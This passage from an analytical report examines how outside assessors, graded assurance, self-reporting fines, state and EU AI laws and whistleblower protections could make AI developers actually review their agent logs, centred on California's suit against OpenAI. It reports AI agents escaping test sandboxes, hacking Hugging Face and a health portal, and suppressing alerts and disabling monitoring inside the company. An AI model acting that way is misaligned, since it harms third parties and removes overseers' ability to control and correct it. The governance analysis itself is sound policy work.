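
Developers have serious reasons to control what assessors see and publish. They worry that an evaluator's staff could pass secrets to a rival, and that risk is obvious when the evaluator works inside several competing companies. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for confidential material before publication, and its understanding with OpenAI was that the company would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report for that purpose.

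The critics mostly accept this and object to restrictions that go further. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's researchers may talk to. If anyone else approaches the researchers, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages either. She thinks assessors discover their blind spots by interviewing employees.

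A list of approved employees does little to protect secrets when the assessor is already reading source code under a confidentiality agreement. But it could easily discourage an engineer who knows, for example, that the team stopped reading alerts in August, because the engineer would have to raise the matter with OpenAI listening. The engineer may also know that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was how they had shared information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other staff a reason to be careful. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He now believes OpenAI "wants to quietly walk back" Altman's promise.

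OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also points to a procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This term is better than it first appears, because a refusal is informative and a developer with nothing to hide has little reason to refuse often.

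The agreement handles evidence similarly. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports. But an embarrassing log often contains real secrets too. A transcript of an agent misusing a key during an unreleased experiment could legitimately be redacted on both security and intellectual property grounds. Somebody other than OpenAI should decide such cases, perhaps a regulator or a retired judge who can read the full version in private.

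### Grading the arrangements

Financial auditors grade how much readers can rely on their work. An auditor giving limited assurance reports only that it noticed nothing to suggest a problem. An auditor giving reasonable assurance has tested enough to state a positive opinion. For log monitoring, an assessor giving limited assurance would state that "we saw no sign of skipped reviews", while one giving reasonable assurance would state that "the developer reviewed at least 99% of its transcripts". The assessor could support the second statement by reopening 299 random transcripts and finding a genuine review behind every one. Neither grade would cover sessions that the developer never logged.

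Proposals for grading outside tests of AI usually rank the tests by how much access the tester has to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds material such as the chain of thought, and white-box access lets the tester inspect the model's internal computation. White-box access with full background information probably gives the most accurate picture of what a model can do. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 to look for scheming and subversion of oversight, but even full access to a model cannot show that the developer skipped a review of its logs. A grade for monitoring should instead depend on access to transcripts, review records and staff.

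Independence should be graded separately from access, because an assessor can have excellent access and poor independence. The least independent assessor is one that the developer chooses, pays and does other business with. An assessor with its own funding is more independent but still needs the developer's invitation. The most independent arrangement, which nobody has yet, would be an assessor that a regulator assigns, a common fund pays for and the developer cannot dismiss.

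By these standards, the summer pilot raised r at OpenAI considerably for the period it covered, because the researchers saw the code and got an awkward number published. It did little to raise r after 11 August, because a developer that knows the assessors have left can stop reviewing the next day. The Frontier Risk Report raised r less at each company, because METR relied heavily on what the companies told it and the companies could withdraw. METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic deter lapses better than a single visit would, because Anthropic can expect another review within months. However, they start from what Anthropic chose to write, so they could miss a lapse that its report left out.

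Accenture could have the highest chance of finding a lapse, with employee-like access for years and the job of checking safety commitments. But it is much harder to believe that Accenture would report one while Anthropic is paying it. At OpenAI, the assessors Apollo and METR are more likely to report what they find, but they may look only at agreed models and periods, and the company could let its reviews slip for the others. With the invented numbers from the start of the section, raising the chance of reporting from 40% to 80% would double r to about 38%, while letting the assessor look everywhere would raise r only to 32%.

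Developers could easily make the first of those improvements by letting each assessor publish one sentence per quarter that the company may not edit. The assessor would state that the developer had done the monitoring it promised, that it had not, or that the assessor could not tell. Rivals could learn nothing about a model from that sentence, and attackers would learn very little.

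## Attaching consequences to a lapse without punishing developers for looking

If an assessor reports that a developer skipped its reviews, the developer has to face some consequence, or it will probably skip them again. Lost trust is one consequence, and the law can add others. But if the law fined a developer for every incident in which a model does harm, the developer could reduce its fines by reading fewer logs, because many incidents come to light only when somebody at the company reads them.

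The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that is liable for its employees' crimes has a reason to prevent them by watching its staff more closely. But watching also turns up crimes that the government would have missed, and the company then pays for those too. If the second effect is larger, stricter liability makes the company watch less, and crime can go up. The problem may be worse for an AI developer because no court can punish a model, whereas the threat of prison gives employees some reason to behave even when their employer isn't watching.

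### Three penalties in one example

Suppose ten incidents occur at the hypothetical developer in a quarter, whether or not it reviews its logs. Reviews would find eight of them. Outsiders have a 10% chance of finding any given incident by themselves. Reviewing costs the developer 20 and saves it 30, because it can repair its models sooner. Without penalties, it would review and be 10 better off.

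Now the state fines the developer 10 for every incident that comes to light, and it eventually learns of everything the developer finds, through a subpoena or a leak. On average, one incident surfaces without reviews and 8.2 surface with them, so reviewing raises the average total fine from 10 to 82. Any fine above about 1.4 per incident would make this developer stop reviewing, though it would review willingly without fines.

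Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out a remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). An offender who comes forward should pay only what they could have expected to pay by keeping quiet. In the example, that is 10% of 10, or 1. The developer reviews its logs, reports eight incidents and pays 8. The two it missed cost it another 2 on average, so it expects to pay 10 in total, exactly what it would have paid without reviews. The fines no longer affect its decision, and it reviews because reviewing saves it money. Each incident still costs it 1 on average, so it has as much reason as before to prevent them. (The state should set the reduced fine slightly below 1, so that reporting is a little better than silence.)

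This remedy no longer discourages the developer from looking, but it doesn't require reviews or reward them. If reviews saved the developer only 5 instead of 30, it would lose 15 by reviewing, so it would skip the reviews despite the reduced fine. A penalty for skipping them would give it a reason to review. Suppose the penalty is 40 and an assessor has a 50% chance of catching a skipped quarter. The table gives the developer's total cost under each rule, which is the fines plus the cost of reviewing, minus what reviewing saves. A negative number is a gain.

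| Penalty | Reviews, saving 30 | Reviews, saving 5 | Doesn't review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 per incident that comes to light | 72 | 97 | 10 |
| 10 per incident, cut to 1 for prompt self-reporting | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 40 for skipping the reviews | −10 | 15 | 20 |
| Both of the previous two | 0 | 25 | 30 |

Only the last two rules make the developer review in both cases. The combination is better than the penalty for skipped reviews alone, which would let a developer that read every transcript run dangerous tests as carelessly as it liked without paying a fine.

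In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico reached a similar conclusion about factories that audit their own pollution. They showed that a fine gives the right incentives if it depends on how hard the firm looked for the violation. A regulator usually can't see that effort, so they suggested stand-ins, such as how the regulator found out about the violation, whether the firm disclosed it and whether the firm fixed it. With log monitoring, published hashes and reopened samples would let a regulator observe much of the effort directly.

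The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a similar policy since the 1990s. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. If the firm meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the agency waives 75% of that part. It gives no reduction to a firm that repeats a violation at the same site within three years.

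An AI version would need that last condition, because a developer that paid 1 for each of fifty escapes from the same test environment might find this cheaper than repairing the environment. The developer should also get no discount for reporting an incident that the victim has already reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

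### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report what the law requires, for making false statements about catastrophic risk, and for departing from their own published safety frameworks. It doesn't fine them merely for having an incident, which would be much worse. But the law doesn't require log monitoring or independent verification. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a developer has to describe whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but doesn't have to meet any particular standard.

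The most relevant disclosure under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* is the summary that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would arguably have nothing to summarise. The law also exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public doesn't receive them.

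The deadline for reporting incidents has a similar weakness. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, so one that never looks may never have to report. KQED says the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack partly because of an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The regulator would still have to prove the deception and the higher risk.

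The law requires developers to carry out any specific monitoring they promise in their frameworks, so a developer that promises nothing specific has little to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, complained to Fortune (2026) about how low a standard this sets. His group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The second accusation, reported in September by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, was that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The law is much easier to enforce against missing paperwork than against missing monitoring, because anyone can notice that a promised document is absent from a website, where a skipped review wouldn't show.

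The maximum penalty is also small for companies of this size. With a 10% chance of exposure, a $1 million fine averages out to $100,000, which would hardly pay for one engineer on the monitoring team. A false statement carries no penalty if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that never measured its coverage may find it easier to claim that it honestly believed the monitoring was complete.

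New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what a developer's framework must cover, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. As in California, developers must send regular summaries of their internal-use assessments, but the law doesn't require log reviews or outside audits of them. Penalties for false statements can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Polk, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

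New York's incident reports could do more to reward monitoring. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the required contents as the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. None of these would show whether the incident was found by the developer's own monitoring or by someone outside the company. The state's Department of Financial Services, which will receive the reports, has the power to make rules. If it added questions about who found the incident and how long that took, it would have two of the stand-ins that Pfaff and Sanchirico recommended.

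The department may also pass incident reports to the attorney general, who enforces the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Neither New York nor California guarantees a lower penalty to developers that report early. An honest report could therefore become evidence in a different lawsuit.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits starting in 2028. How much they help will depend on what the auditors test. If auditors only confirm that a developer has published its framework and filed its summaries, outsiders will be hardly more likely to learn that it skipped a review. Auditors who rechecked a few hundred random transcripts could detect a developer that had skipped even 1% of its reviews.

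The European Union threatens much larger fines. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. It also calls for independent external evaluators to test models in most cases. But testing a model is not the same as checking its developer's log reviews, and the code lists monitoring inputs and outputs as one of several possible safeguards.

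Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A developer therefore has much more reason to fear misleading the Commission about its monitoring than exaggerating in a blog post. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That may exclude some of the internal work that outsiders most want monitored, although companies that sign the code agree to consider risks across the model's whole life.

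The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on paper than California or New York. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the agreement is nonbinding, so a company that ignored it would not be liable under the accord itself. The company might still be liable under ordinary consumer law if it told the public that it was complying.

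In August, OpenAI itself urged California to require monitoring of new models while developers train and evaluate them, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the expense could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. The danger is real but manageable, because SB 53 already reserves many of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a monitoring duty could use the same threshold. A monitoring duty would also address the problem of the vague framework, because a developer could no longer avoid a violation by promising nothing.

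### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own technical report gives this some support, since it describes on-call staff looking into an alert in June and letting the test continue.

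California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Both apply to businesses in general, and they let the state challenge OpenAI's statements about monitoring without first showing that the attack was a reportable incident under SB 53.

Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and that number drew the most attention. It came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. NPR adds that the figure is higher than both what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found.

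This is very close to the situation Arlen described. Suppose two developers each lost control of their agents 100 times. One searches its logs thoroughly and finds 80 cases, while the other barely looks and finds five. If both answer a subpoena truthfully, the careful developer appears sixteen times worse. Outsiders can't tell whether 80 cases reflect unusually bad models or a good search unless they know how many runs OpenAI searched, how it searched them and what it counted as a loss of control.

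According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. These include OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise against publishing that kind of research.

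But much of the complaint concerns monitoring that OpenAI allegedly failed to do, or claimed to have done when it hadn't. The company learned of its most serious incident only when Hugging Face told it, and NPR reports that it later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If a court penalised OpenAI for these lapses, developers would have a stronger reason to review their logs.

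The effect on other developers will depend partly on what the court counts as a violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, but the total would rise with the number of incidents the company found. If the court instead counted misleading statements about monitoring, it would penalise the false promise, and the total could be far higher. In an earlier case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh, California's courts counted deceptive communications separately, and the penalties came to about $302 million. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

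OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. This reply has some merit. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But the problem being common does not excuse OpenAI, because it told the public that its own monitoring was robust.

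The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta's office says it received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company told reporters that it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In response, the state cites an Australian government health statistics portal that an OpenAI agent broke into in June. A list of all 80 incidents, with the severity of each and how OpenAI found it, would settle much of this argument. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

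Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could achieve two things. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. Such an order would come close to the binding commitment that worked well in the one-round game, because a company that quietly disobeys a court order risks being held in contempt, but somebody would still have to check that OpenAI was obeying. The suit could also produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Myrow notes that this may not happen if the case settles before trial.

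Discovery can expose old lapses only if the records still exist. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Perhaps developers should have a general duty to preserve records, since a developer that expects a lawsuit has an obvious reason to delete its logs sooner.

A separate suit by four nonprofits gives developers less reason to avoid looking for incidents. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They too cite incidents that the companies were investigating, which they say numbered first in the dozens, then the hundreds, then the thousands. But they want a court order rather than a payment for each incident, so finding more incidents would not directly increase what a developer owes.

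A state could keep suits like Bonta's and still protect honest searches by barring prosecutors from using an incident report as the sole evidence against a developer that filed it promptly. Prosecutors could still use any other evidence of the same incident. The protection should not cover false statements or skipped reviews. A developer with bad models and good monitoring would then face a moderate penalty instead of the full one faced by a developer that had stopped monitoring.

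### Employees who already know

A regulator can also learn of a lapse from an employee. Someone who saw an email cancelling the reviews, for example, could report that the monitoring team stopped work in August, even without access to the logs.

Even if each employee is unlikely to report a lapse, the chance that someone will rises with the number who know about it. If twelve employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given quarter, the chance of at least one report is about 11%. That is just enough to keep even the developer that depends less on trust in the repeated game reviewing its logs. If only two people know, the chance is 2%. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because one visible act of retaliation can silence all twelve. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

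SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. An employee who knows only that nobody is reading the logs would struggle to meet the first condition. But if the developer's published framework promises those reviews, skipping them breaks the law, which meets the second. A developer can make its promise more credible by writing specific review rates into its framework, because those employees are then legally protected if they report a lapse.

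The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who runs agents from an unlogged script. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected violation to the government. Neither law protects someone who goes to a journalist as clearly. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

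A report to the Attorney General also doesn't inform the public. Officials may share it with the Legislature, the Governor or other agencies, but they must first give heavy weight to trade secrets and security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of such reports. For customers, r rises only if the state acts on the reports. The state has at least shown some interest. Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward when it announced the suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

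Paying whistleblowers would help counter the temptation to stay quiet to protect the value of their shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no reward, and its penalties are too low to fund a large enough one. A 30% share of the $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, and an early employee of a leading AI company may hold shares worth many times that.

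Without waiting for a better law, a developer could release all its staff and contractors, in writing, from any confidentiality duty that would stop them telling a regulator about skipped reviews. It could also let anyone who reports a skipped review to the regulator keep their shares.
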